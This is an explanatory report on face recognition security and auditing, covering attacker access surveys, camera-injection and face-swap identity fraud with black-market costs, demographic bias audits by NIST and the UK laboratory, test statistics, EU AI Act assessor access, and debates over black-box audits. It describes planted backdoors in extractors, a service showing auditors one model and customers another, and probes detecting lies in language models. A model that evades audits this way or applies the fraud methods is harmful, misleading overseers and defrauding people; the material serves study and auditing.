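Cao and colleagues could work out some of the reasons their attacks failed because the products rejected certain pictures outright. Usually a service returns only a low score, which doesn't show whether the extractor was robust to the change, the service cropped the face differently, or it compressed the file. Someone with the weights could test each explanation separately.

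Kim and colleagues found that pictures of men prepared without queries matched 48% of the LFW targets but only 0.01% of the FairFace targets, on the same service at the same threshold. A researcher with the weights could compare the embeddings and find out why, but one without them can only try more photographs.

Suppliers can also replace their models without notice. If somebody repeats the CompareFaces test next year and gets 40% instead of 90%, Amazon may have improved the model, added a filter or changed how it calculates scores. Testing unaltered pictures of the same people again would help distinguish these explanations, but only if the original researchers had published the scores for those pictures.

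Scores from different services aren't comparable. A score of 61 on Aliyun and a score of 40 on Tencent both correspond to an expected false match rate of one in 1,000, so a study that used a threshold of 60 for every service would test Tencent at a much stricter setting. Other researchers also can't repeat a test on a company that the study doesn't name.

### How much access attackers usually have

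Surveys of people who build machine learning systems give some idea of how often an attacker could get the access these experiments assume. Kumar and colleagues surveyed 28 organisations in 2020, and *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports that most participants didn't know how to respond to attacks on their models and worried mainly about poisoning. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) cites a recent survey in which almost 90% of organisations said they weren't equipped to protect their models. If this is the same survey, that is 25 of the 28.

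Some companies don't try to hide their weights. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Sun and colleagues, which found that 41% of mobile apps with machine learning models did nothing to protect those models. Anyone who unpacks such an app may be able to copy its model.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could do with one of their projects, including how many queries they could make. A white-box evasion attack requires both the model and the ability to submit inputs, and only 4.1% reported that outsiders had both. Without the model requirement, the share rose to 34.6%.

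| Queries allowed | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 15.6% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

Kim and colleagues' attack needs about 5,000 queries for the first target, and the forehead patch GaP needs about 10,000. Between 17% and 24% of these projects would allow enough queries for either attack, depending on where the projects in the fourth row fall within their range. Most of the published query attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared with their survey needed 100 to 1,000 queries. Few projects set a limit in that range, as owners tended to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number.

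The 4.1% may understate how many models an attacker could study with full access. In the same survey, 48.1% of participants said they took a model from someone else and trained it further. If the original model is public, attackers can download it, even if the owner truthfully reports that outsiders can't see the finished model. The survey covered all kinds of machine learning projects, from healthcare to cars, so its figures may not hold for face recognition, where a service sold by the query has to let customers query the model.

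Practitioners also judge attacks differently from researchers. Cao and colleagues surveyed 40 industry workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and asked them to compare attacks that make nearly invisible changes with attacks that make obvious ones, such as patches and coloured light. Of the workers, 78% thought the obvious attacks were more harmful and 98% thought they were easier to carry out. Half said customers had already reported problems with attacks of this kind.

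The participants rated AdvColor the most threatening attack, but this is weak evidence because the people who invented AdvColor wrote the survey and showed participants each attack's performance before asking for ratings. The preference for cheap equipment over invisible changes is more believable, since nobody is watching an unattended door who might notice a purple light. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) likewise found that practitioners seemed more concerned about ordinary threats, such as stolen access and botnets, than about attacks on models.

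### Crimes on record

The best-known fraud involving face recognition took place in Shanghai. AVID (2023), a database of AI failures, records that two people deceived the tax office's face recognition service, starting in 2018. They set up a shell company, sent invoices to supposed clients through the tax system and collected $77 million. The case is also in MITRE ATLAS, the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The security team at the Chinese company Ant Group supplied the account.

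PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, a copy of the catalogue entry, reports that the fraudsters used a virtual camera app. Such an app feeds software a prepared video in place of the live picture from the phone's camera. The video showed the victim's face, so the face matcher correctly reported a match. The attack exploited the assumption that the picture came from a living person in front of the phone.

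Even an extractor that never confused two people would have made the same decision. Hiding the extractor's weights did not stop these attackers, who would have gained nothing from seeing them. AVID nevertheless files the case under "Adversarial Example", the usual term for an input altered to make a model err. Anyone counting such entries would overestimate how often criminals exploit errors in the model itself.

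The equipment for this kind of fraud was cheap. *The Living Dead Hacking Mobile Face Recognition SDK* (Wang, 2023) lists black-market prices of $5 for a set of identity photographs, $300 for software and training videos, and $250 for a modified device. Attacking the first victim would therefore cost $555, and each further victim would cost $5. Wang also reports that two young men defeated a local bank's face recognition in 2019 and opened 76 fake accounts.

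Newer tools can put another person's face onto the attacker's moving head, so the video can respond to instructions such as "turn left". In December 2025, *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) reported that MITRE ATLAS had added a case in which testers combined face-swapping with a virtual camera to pass a mobile identity service's liveness check and complete verification under a false identity. The attack replaces the live feed in software, bypassing the physical camera (Mobile ID World, *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC*).

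That case was an exercise in a test environment by testers from iProov, a biometrics company with a commercial interest in the problem. The exercise shows that the method can still work, but not how often criminals use it. MITRE's testers have also attacked a commercial face identification service with a physical disguise. They combined techniques aimed at the model with ordinary hacking methods such as finding valid accounts, according to PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*.

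Few other cases are on record. In *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, Tuovinen and Halunen searched six incident databases in November 2023 for confirmed events in which somebody deliberately exploited a weakness in an AI component and caused real harm. Six cases met all the conditions, and only the Chinese tax fraud involved face recognition. Another 27 met them partially, mostly because well-meaning testers had demonstrated a weakness without harming anyone. Across this wider set, flat photographs, special masks and identical twins had fooled face recognition systems.

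Tuovinen and Halunen say they probably missed some incidents. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues combined published reports with newly collected ones and still had only 32 AI security incidents of all kinds. They found that published reports often leave out crucial information about the company and its system, which makes it hard to learn what the attackers wanted or how to prevent a repeat.

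### Did the attackers need the model?

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers don't compute gradients, since they have easier ways to reach their goals. A model is only one part of a working system, and an attacker can bypass it. The Shanghai fraud fits this argument well, because a $555 kit was available and the fraudsters had no reason to study an extractor.

Their evidence comes mainly from other fields. In slides presenting the paper, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) report finding no incident caused by adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database. They then looked at web pages that had confused a security company's phishing detector, about 9,000 of them in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades.

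Apruzzese and colleagues also looked at a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Most research papers count only queries, which leaves out the attacker's working time. They also quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who thinks that building a tool to produce many varied attacks without an obvious signature takes more resources than calculating the attack.

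If Berlin is right, giving criminals the weights would reduce only a small part of their costs, which suggests that secrecy prevents less crime than the laboratory results imply. The model's mistakes may still be harmful, since Kim and colleagues' method and AdvColor both exploit the model's behaviour without computing its gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) similarly notes that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best one.

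The lack of recorded cases is also weak evidence, particularly for attacks that leave no victim. Fraud victims can notice that money is missing, yet the Shanghai scheme, which began in 2018, led to a prosecution only in 2020, by Wang's account. A wanted person who walks past a police camera unrecognised leaves no victim and perhaps no sign that anything went wrong. The true proportions are unknown, but if investigators noticed one attack in ten and published the method for one in ten of those, each recorded case would represent a hundred attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove their claim.

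Later papers have repeated the claim without adding much evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about software that detects network intrusions, states that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade detection. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it is not independent evidence.

The economic argument also depends on which attack is currently cheapest. If identity services start blocking virtual cameras reliably, some criminals may attack the model instead, and a hundred queries per victim would not cost them much. Physical disguises are a less certain alternative. *ProjAttacker* notes that earlier physical attacks frequently fail liveness checks.

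An attacker's options also depend on who controls the camera. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists manipulating what a sensor captures as a separate kind of access from seeing or querying the model. A remote identity check runs on the customer's own phone, so a fraudster can replace the camera feed at home. Ana's employer owns the camera at its door, so Ben would have to tamper with the equipment to replace its feed.

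## Audits of commercial and police face recognition

Auditors want to know how often a system fails for ordinary people, whereas an attacker needs only one failure. Most public knowledge about errors in face recognition comes from auditors who could run systems on labelled photographs without seeing the systems' weights.

### Gender Shades and Amazon's reply

The best-known early audit, *Gender Shades* (Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, 2018), tested how accurately services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ label faces as male or female, rather than how accurately they match faces. It used portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, grouped by sex and skin type. *Actionable Auditing* (Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test and added services from Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the percentage of faces that each service labelled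 wrongly.

| Service | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2019 | Lighter-skinned men, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 0.3 | 17.0 | 0.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.8 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | 31.4 | 0.0 |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | 22.5 | 0.0 |

Auditors don't need many photographs to find errors this large. Amazon's service mislabelled about 85 of some 270 darker-skinned women. The standard error is about three percentage points, far too small to explain a 31-point gap.

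Amazon objected that labelling a face as male or female is a different task from recognising a person, and that the audit did not measure matching at the threshold of 99 that Amazon recommended to police. It also said that the researchers had used an outdated version of its service, and that its own test had produced no false matches at 99. Buolamwini replied that a company with one biased face product has reason to doubt its others. The audit had also scored the labels as the service returned them, which is what a customer would see. In an open letter, a group of AI researchers supported the audit and pointed out that no law required police to follow Amazon's advice on thresholds.

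Amazon was right that gender classification and face matching are different tasks. A rate of wrong gender labels can't be converted into a false match rate, and a similarity threshold doesn't affect that rate of wrong labels. This is a reason to test matching too, which outsiders can do without the weights. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* credits *Gender Shades* with prompting NIST to measure demographic differences in 2019. NIST itself listed studies of gender estimation among its reasons.

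### How NIST tests software it cannot read

Developers send NIST a compiled library, which NIST runs on its own computers with government photographs. The developers never receive these photographs, so they can't train their models on them. Because developers can train on a public set, such as the photographs of parliamentarians, it is harder to know how much of an improvement on that set would carry over to other faces.

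NIST's *FRTE Demographics* measures how false match rates differ between groups by comparing good frontal portraits of two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. These pairs are harder to tell apart than random ones, which would include many people who look nothing alike. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that the overall false match rate is 0.00003, or one in about 33,000, and then calculates the rate separately for 50 groups (five regions, five age groups and two sexes).

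NIST measures false non-matches by comparing good portraits with medium-quality photographs from airport immigration desks, at a threshold that gives a false match rate of 0.00001. These errors depend heavily on the camera. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a fixed camera photographs very tall and very short people at an angle. False matches between similar faces, however, occur even in excellent photographs. A buyer can therefore learn more from NIST about an algorithm's false matches than about its false non-matches, which the buyer needs to measure with its own cameras.

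Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the leading developers in NIST's one-to-one tests changed in the September 2026 update, but differences between demographic groups persisted. Rankings also depend on the kind of photograph. In the March 2026 update, one of ROC's algorithms came fourth on police mugshots but 14th when one of the faces was turned at least 45 degrees from the camera, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1*.

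The top-performing face recognition system as of March 2025 wrongly matched women over 65 from West Africa 358 times as often as men aged 35 to 50 from Eastern Europe, according to an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists. Candelario (2026) cites the analysis, writing for CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. If the men's false match rate were one in a million (an invented figure), the women's would be about one in 2,800. A search through a gallery of 1,000 strangers from the searched person's own group would then produce a false match 0.1% of the time for the men and about 30% of the time for the women.

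A ratio between the highest and lowest of 50 groups somewhat exaggerates the difference, because chance raises some groups' measured rates and lowers others. If all 50 groups had the same true rate and each produced about ten false matches on average, the highest group would typically have around four times as many as the lowest, far below the ratio of 358. NIST also publishes measures that depend less on the extremes, such as the average ratio between East African and Eastern European faces across all ages and both sexes.

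### The UK police search algorithm

The judges in the Bridges case found that South Wales Police had never checked whether NeoFace was biased. The National Physical Laboratory (2023), the UK's measurement institute, later tested face recognition for that force and the Metropolitan Police under a contract awarded at the end of 2021. In 2022, it collected new photographs for the tests.

The Home Office then asked the National Physical Laboratory to test another product, version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan, on the same photographs. Police use it to search the Police National Database for people seen in crime footage. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test and reports its results by group.

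The photographs showed 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets. Each person posed for a custody-style portrait and for several less formal pictures, including selfies. The laboratory added one portrait of each volunteer to about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers from six groups defined by ethnicity and sex. It then searched this gallery with the other pictures. The right person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

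That result gives little information about false matches. In 3,914 further searches, the laboratory left out the volunteer's own portrait, so any candidate the software returned was the wrong person. The table shows, in per cent, how often the software found the right person among its first two candidates, and how often it returned anyone when that person's portrait was left out.

| Group | Right person found, threshold 0.9 | Right person found, threshold 0.8 | Wrong person returned, threshold 0.85 | Wrong person returned, threshold 0.8 | Wrong person returned, threshold 0.7 |
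|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 91.9 | 99.0 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 32.6 |
| Asian women | 96.9 | 99.2 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 48.0 |
| Asian men | 99.0 | 99.6 | 0.4 | 5.3 | 38.6 |
| Black women | 90.1 | 99.4 | 1.2 | 9.9 | 71.6 |
| Black men | 83.0 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 26.8 |
| White women | 92.1 | 98.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 14.9 |
| White men | 90.5 | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.4 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the software found nearly everyone who was in the gallery, but it returned a wrong person in one in ten searches for Black women who weren't. At 0.9, it returned no wrong candidates for any group, which removed the measured difference in false positives. But it then missed matches at different rates, failing to find 17% of Black men and 1% of Asian men.

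At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 0.04% for White people overall and 5.5% for Black people, about 137 times as high. The difference is real (the laboratory puts the probability of a result like this by chance below one in 1,000), but its size is very uncertain. The standard error of the White figure is also 0.04 percentage points, as expected if a single person caused every false positive in that group.

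The laboratory also estimated who would be wrongly returned as the first result if police searched for people in proportion to arrests. At a threshold of 0.7, 9% of these people would be Black women and 29% would be White men. The laboratory remarks that the mix of people police search for can matter more than the algorithm's bias, but in the arrest figures it used, Black women were only 1% of arrests and White men 69%. Black women's share of the wrong results exceeds their share of arrests partly because they appeared in a sixth of the photographs in the test gallery. Without a threshold, they would be 4% of the first results, so the threshold roughly doubles their share.

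The rates also depend on the size of the gallery. If each stored photograph had the same independent chance of a false match, a gallery ten times as large would raise the overall rate at 0.8 from 2.7% to 1 − 0.973^10, or about 24%. This estimate is rough because, as NIST warns, some search algorithms don't simply compare the new face with every entry in turn. NIST recommends testing searches directly.

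Cognitec released the tested version in 2020, according to Biometric Update, and had reached version 5.9 when the results came out in December 2025. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) shows that the UK's data protection regulator had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police. The test needed the software, 401 volunteers and photographs that the laboratory had collected by 2022, so hidden weights did not keep the regulator from learning of the bias sooner. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC) concluded in a statement that police had used the technology without adequate safeguards.

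### What the police inspectorate found

In November 2026, the police inspectorate HMICFRS reported on how forces use face recognition searches. UK police made 291,341 of them in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to Candelario's summary of the findings. In some cases officers relied on a possible match without enough other checks. Forces also kept custody photographs they should have deleted, and didn't always record their searches, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why.

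How many of those possible matches were wrong? The laboratory's error rates allow a rough calculation. Let m be the share of searched people who are in the database. At a threshold of 0.8, the software returns somebody for about 99% of them and for 2.7% of the rest, so

0.99m + 0.027(1 − m) = 0.74

This gives m ≈ 0.74, and only about 1% of the searches that returned someone would be for a person who wasn't in the database. At a threshold of 0.7, m falls to about 0.62 and the share rises to about 17%. Over the year's searches, the number of misleading results would rise from roughly 2,000 to roughly 36,000. The calculation assumes that every force used this algorithm with a similar gallery and photographs as good as the laboratory's, though real footage is often much worse. Even so, the calculation shows why an inspector needs the threshold and the search records more urgently than the weights.

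Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that the data regulator's audits found better compliance for live face recognition than for searches of stored images, and that police forces still needed to check their systems for accuracy and bias. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, announces an independent watchdog.

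The Home Office has also bought a new algorithm, which it describes as having "no statistically significant" bias, according to a news report held by the AI Incident Database. This is presumably the algorithm from the French company Idemia that the National Physical Laboratory tested for a planned national matching service, as reported in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). An algorithm can fit that description and still have different error rates for different groups. In the Cognitec test, the software returned a wrong person for 1.2% of Black women's searches at a threshold of 0.85 and for no White people's, and the laboratory judged the differences at that threshold too small to be significant. The test included only 60 Black women, so a difference had to be fairly large to be statistically significant.

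### How many comparisons are enough

Zero errors in a test doesn't mean an error rate of zero. If the true false match rate is p, the chance of seeing no false matches in n independent comparisons is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the p that solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or approximately p = 3/n

With 30,000 comparisons, p comes to 0.0000999. No false matches in 30,000 independent comparisons therefore supports a rate below about one in 10,000. A buyer who needs a lower rate needs a larger test:

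| False match rate to support | Comparisons needed, with no false matches | Fewest people, if every pair counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 246 |
| 1 in 33,000 (NIST's overall rate) | 100,000 | 448 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 2,450 |

The last column is optimistic because the 30,135 pairs formed by a group of 246 people aren't independent. If the extractor confuses one woman's face with many others, she alone can cause a dozen false matches, and a test that happens to leave her out will make the extractor look too accurate. A test in which nobody appears in more than one pair avoids this, but would need 60,000 people for the first row.

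Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, measured how many independent comparisons the official test amounts to for IJB-C, a widely used set of photographs of 3,531 people. They repeatedly resampled the people, rather than the comparisons, and recorded how much the measured false match rate varied. The test has 15.6 million comparisons between different people, who form 6.2 million pairs. Those comparisons were equivalent to only about 2.7 million independent ones at a false match rate of one in a million, and about 1.2 million at one in 10,000.

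At a false match rate of one in a million, 2.7 million comparisons should produce about 2.7 independent false matches. Two common rules of thumb set the minimum for reporting a rate at 10 and 30 such matches, respectively. Researchers still often publish IJB-C results at one in a million.

The same reasoning applies to the police test. The Cognitec software produced no false positives in 3,914 searches at a threshold of 0.9, which would support a false positive rate below 0.08% if the searches were independent. But each volunteer appears in about ten of them. Counting people instead of searches raises the upper limit to 3/401, or about 0.75%, and to about 5% for the 60 Black women alone. The true limits are probably between those given by the two counts.

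Larger samples don't solve the problem of failures planted for chosen people. Even if all 401 volunteers had passed every test, a failure could still affect 0.7% of the population, or 420,000 people in a country of 60 million. An attacker who tampers with an extractor may want it to fail for only one person, whom a random test of 401 residents would include about once in 150,000 tries. An operator can check each person in its own gallery or watch list separately, but an outside auditor usually has neither.

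### When the model has already seen the test

Even a large test can overstate a model's accuracy if the people in it also appeared in the model's training data. Training teaches the model to tell those particular people apart, so it rarely confuses them, but it may do much worse on people who weren't in that data.

Dai and colleagues measured the effect in November 2026. They trained a model on WebFace42M, a public collection of 42 million photographs of about two million people, and tested it on people from another collection, MS1MV3. According to an independent extractor, 88.6% of the people in MS1MV3 were also in WebFace42M. They then removed those people and duplicate entries from the test without changing the model. The table shows the false non-match rate before and after.

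| False match rate | All test people | Without people from the training data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.46% | 1.65% | 3.6 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.71% | 4.49% | 6.3 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.38% | 19.14% | 13.9 |

In 20 trials, the researchers removed the same number of people at random, and the rate at one in a million stayed between 1.24% and 1.87%, so a smaller test set wasn't the cause.

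On a logarithmic scale, about half of the effect at the strictest setting came from the difference in thresholds. A false match rate of one in a million required a cosine threshold of 0.53 on the cleaned test set but only 0.34 on the full set, because the full set lacked the most confusable pairs of strangers. The rest of the effect came from the model recognising unfamiliar people less reliably, even at the same threshold.

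This exaggerated claim is also a security problem for the buyer. Suppose a supplier uses the full test set to choose a threshold that should accept one stranger in a million. Dai and colleagues found that, at that threshold, the model rejected 4.72% of genuine pairs in the cleaned set, close to the 4.49% it rejected when tuned to one false match in 100,000. These figures suggest that, with people the model hadn't seen, the system would accept nearly ten times as many strangers as the supplier promised.

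The overlap between training and test data also distorts comparisons between suppliers. On the full test set, at a false match rate of one in a million, the researchers' model missed about a third as many genuine matches as a public InsightFace model. Once the test set excluded people the researchers' model had trained on, it missed about two-thirds as many, so more than half of its apparent advantage came from the overlap.

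Earlier research found much smaller effects, of at most about one percentage point, because it measured overall accuracy at lenient settings. Dai and colleagues cite a study by Wu and colleagues, which found that 47% of the people in the standard LFW collection were also in MS1MV2, a common training set. Many attack experiments on public extractors used LFW photographs, so some may have used thresholds that are too low for people outside the training set.

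Hidden training data makes all this hard to check. Dai and colleagues compared each test person with a photograph of each of the two million people in the training collection. An auditor of a closed model can't do that, and has to accept the supplier's word that it removed test subjects from the training data. The supplier can be wrong even if it publishes its method. The developers of WebFace42M had described removing people who were in IJB-C, but the audit still flagged 14.3% of IJB-C's people. A human reviewer confirmed about 69% of the sampled flags that could be judged, which suggests a real overlap of about 10%. Other researchers can't easily get a copy of WebFace42M to repeat the audit, because its official site no longer works.

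An auditor who can't inspect the training data can test the model on people who are unlikely to be in it. In two test sets of masked faces taken from web pictures of Chinese celebrities, the audit flagged 60% and 49% of people. In three sets of photographs that researchers took, it flagged between 0% and 0.3%. These results favour testing with NIST's border photographs and the laboratory's newly photographed volunteers over web pictures, although some of the professional actors and extras among the volunteers may have pictures online. Avoiding web pictures doesn't help if a supplier has trained on a government customer's own photographs, which is one reason for an auditor to ask where the training data came from.

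### Accuracy tests and deliberate attacks

None of these audits tests whether recognition withstands a deliberate attack. *Gender Shades* used official portraits of parliamentarians, and NIST's one-to-one evaluation measures errors on photographs from ordinary use. The police laboratory tested Cognitec software on cooperative volunteers, some of whom wore sunglasses or hats but were not trying to fool it. Two of the volunteers were identical twins, whom the software never confused.

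NIST's demographics page lists two separate projects on attacks, MORPH and PAD (presentation attack detection). MORPH tests software that looks for blended photographs of two people, which are similar to the doctored enrolment pictures that Huang et al. made. NIST first reported MORPH results in March 2020. PAD covers tricks such as holding up a printed photograph. Both projects evaluate the detector, so a good result shows that one defence works against the tricks tested, but not how an extractor responds to altered pixels, patterned glasses or poisoned training data.

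Tests of Amazon's face recognition service suggest that a very low false match rate can't stand in for an attack test. An outside laboratory found that the service hardly ever matched two different people, yet Kim and colleagues made it match generated faces to chosen targets in most attempts at its default threshold. The laboratory's rate came from comparing photographs of ordinary people, so it doesn't apply to attackers who search for the rare pictures that the service gets wrong.

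### What EU law lets an assessor see

On paper, the EU's AI Act (2024) goes further than these audits. Article 15 requires suppliers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data, tampered pretrained components and inputs designed to cause errors. Annex VII sets out how an outside assessor, called a notified body, checks whether some face recognition systems meet this and the Act's other requirements.

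The rules cover systems that identify people at a distance, such as a camera searching a crowd. They exclude systems that only confirm a claimed identity, so they probably wouldn't cover Ana's door. A supplier that fully applies the official European technical standards may assess its own system instead of using an outside assessor, called a notified body. If such standards don't exist or the supplier hasn't fully applied them, it must use a notified body. For systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body.

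Annex VII gives the assessor access in stages, starting with the technical documentation. Where relevant, the assessor also gets full access to the training, validation and test data, possibly through a remote connection, but only as far as its task requires. It can ask the supplier for more evidence or tests, and must run adequate tests itself if the supplier's are unsatisfactory.

The assessor may access the model's parameters, including its weights, only after exhausting all other reasonable ways of checking the system and finding them insufficient. The assessor must then make a reasoned request, and access must be necessary for judging whether the system meets the requirements. EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets still applies.

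This order suits an assessor who wants to measure errors, because error rates don't require the weights and access to the training data would allow the kind of overlap check that Dai and colleagues made. It is much less suited to finding a planted failure. A tampered extractor can pass every ordinary accuracy test, so the assessor may have nothing suspicious to cite in a request. The assessor would have to argue that output tests are insufficient in principle, because they can't rule out a failure that affects one person or needs an unknown trigger. Whether a supplier or a court would accept that argument is untested.

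The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category of system. Until then, the Act doesn't require a supplier to let an assessor see the training data or the weights.

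## Experiments on how much access auditors need

The AI Act lets outside assessors see a model's weights only as a last resort, and researchers disagree about whether auditors can do their job without them. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors who can only query a model will miss serious problems. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, regard query access as the minimum an auditor needs and would add more only where the audit's purpose requires it.

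### The dispute over access

An auditor who sees only a model's outputs can test only the inputs someone thinks to try. Casper and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee how a model behaves on all other inputs, so backdoors and other rare failures can go undetected. The auditor also can't tell whether a good answer came from the model or from a filter around it. And a supplier who can guess the test questions can train the model to pass without fixing the underlying flaw.

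With the weights, an auditor can compute gradients, examine the model's internal calculations and retrain it to reveal hidden abilities. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' political views. If an inspector found that nothing inside the model distinguished conservative users from liberal ones, this would be better evidence against flattery than any number of conversations without it. They concede that tools for reading a model's internals are still imperfect. They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to documentation, code, training data and the supplier's own test results. The experts in the Bridges case disagreed about this kind of access, not about access to the weights.

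Cen and Alur compare four things a supplier could hand over: the training data, the training procedure, the architecture without its weights, and the finished model. The first three don't determine how the product behaves, because the same data and procedure can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness. An auditor therefore has to test the finished model, and the least intrusive way is to query it. With queries, an auditor can try invented cases before anyone uses the product. An auditor can also give every supplier the same test, even after a change of architecture, and NIST's tests of face recognition rely on this.

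The two positions are compatible, since something can be both necessary and insufficient. Cen and Alur themselves say that queries can't show what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. But they go too far when they write that a black-box audit's results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. The proofs about remote audits showed that an online service can answer its auditor with one model and its customers with another.

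There is still dispute over how much extra access is worth the risk to the supplier. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure the most valuable of the four as intellectual property. Leaked weights would let a competitor copy the product, and would give attackers the white-box access that made impersonation much easier in *FACESEC*. Casper and colleagues suggest running the auditor's programs on the supplier's machines without letting anyone copy the weights, or having auditors work on site, as inspectors of nuclear facilities do. They also suggest confidentiality contracts, like those in financial auditing, to cover what the auditors learn. They add that the suppliers' own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another.

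Limiting auditors to queries doesn't remove the risk of theft, because anyone who collects enough answers can train a copy of the model. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, try to measure fairness while revealing less. Their auditor submits one person from each group, and the supplier reports only which of the two the model favours, if either. The reply is the same whether the model approves both people or rejects both, so in those cases the auditor doesn't learn the individual decisions.

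They measure the leak by how many candidate models the replies rule out. If the auditor starts with 1,000 candidates and 20 still fit the replies, the audit has leaked log₂(1,000/20), or about 5.6 bits. In tests on data about defendants, borrowers and students, their method leaked much less than one that reconstructs the model, and it usually estimated the fairness gap more accurately after 1,000 queries. The tests used small classifiers of tabular data, though, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent comparison would be for a system that matches pairs of faces.

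### Trading access against queries and computing power

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho varied an auditor's access, data and compute together, whereas most of this debate treats access as the only resource an auditor can lack. For each combination of the three, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to carry out the audit and tested it on cases it hadn't seen.

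Access, the first resource, increased in steps. The probe initially saw only the model's final answer, then the numerical score or word probabilities behind it, and then the values in the model's internal layers, starting with the layer nearest the output. The second resource was the number of queries (or recorded replies, for language models), and the third was the size of the probe, which represented computing power. The auditor never received the weights, so the experiments show the value of seeing a model's intermediate calculations but not the value of gradients or retraining.

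Two of the three tasks were to tell bad cases from good ones. The researchers scored these by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen bad case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

| Audit task | Models audited | Effect of more access | Effect of more queries | Effect of a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
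| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, with larger probes | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Detect substituted answers | 1,500 small classifiers | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69, on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Little |
| Detect lies | 4 large language models | First internal layer adds 0.13 to AUROC | Adds 0.17 without internal layers, 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 with 3,000 replies |

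The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average answers for two groups. If a model says yes to 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. The answers already contain everything the auditor needs, so the main limit is how many of them there are. Suppose an auditor simply counts the answers for 50 people from each group, and each group's true rate is about half. The standard error of the gap is then

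√(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.10

With 5,000 people from each group it falls to 0.01, and the auditor still hasn't looked inside the model.

The benefit of computing power in this task may come largely from the design of the probes. With 100 queries, each probe received 5,450 input numbers, and the smallest probes had layers only one neuron wide, although counting answers requires no neural network.

The general result should carry over to commercial face models, because a false match rate is also an average over outputs, and the sample size needed to measure it doesn't depend on the size of the network. The figures of 0.01 and 0.10 don't carry over, because they come from classifiers with five inputs and fewer than 900 weights. Face auditors also measure much rarer events, so similarity scores could help them more than this experiment suggests. The scores show how close pairs of strangers come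 to the threshold, even when none crosses it.

### Catching a substituted answer

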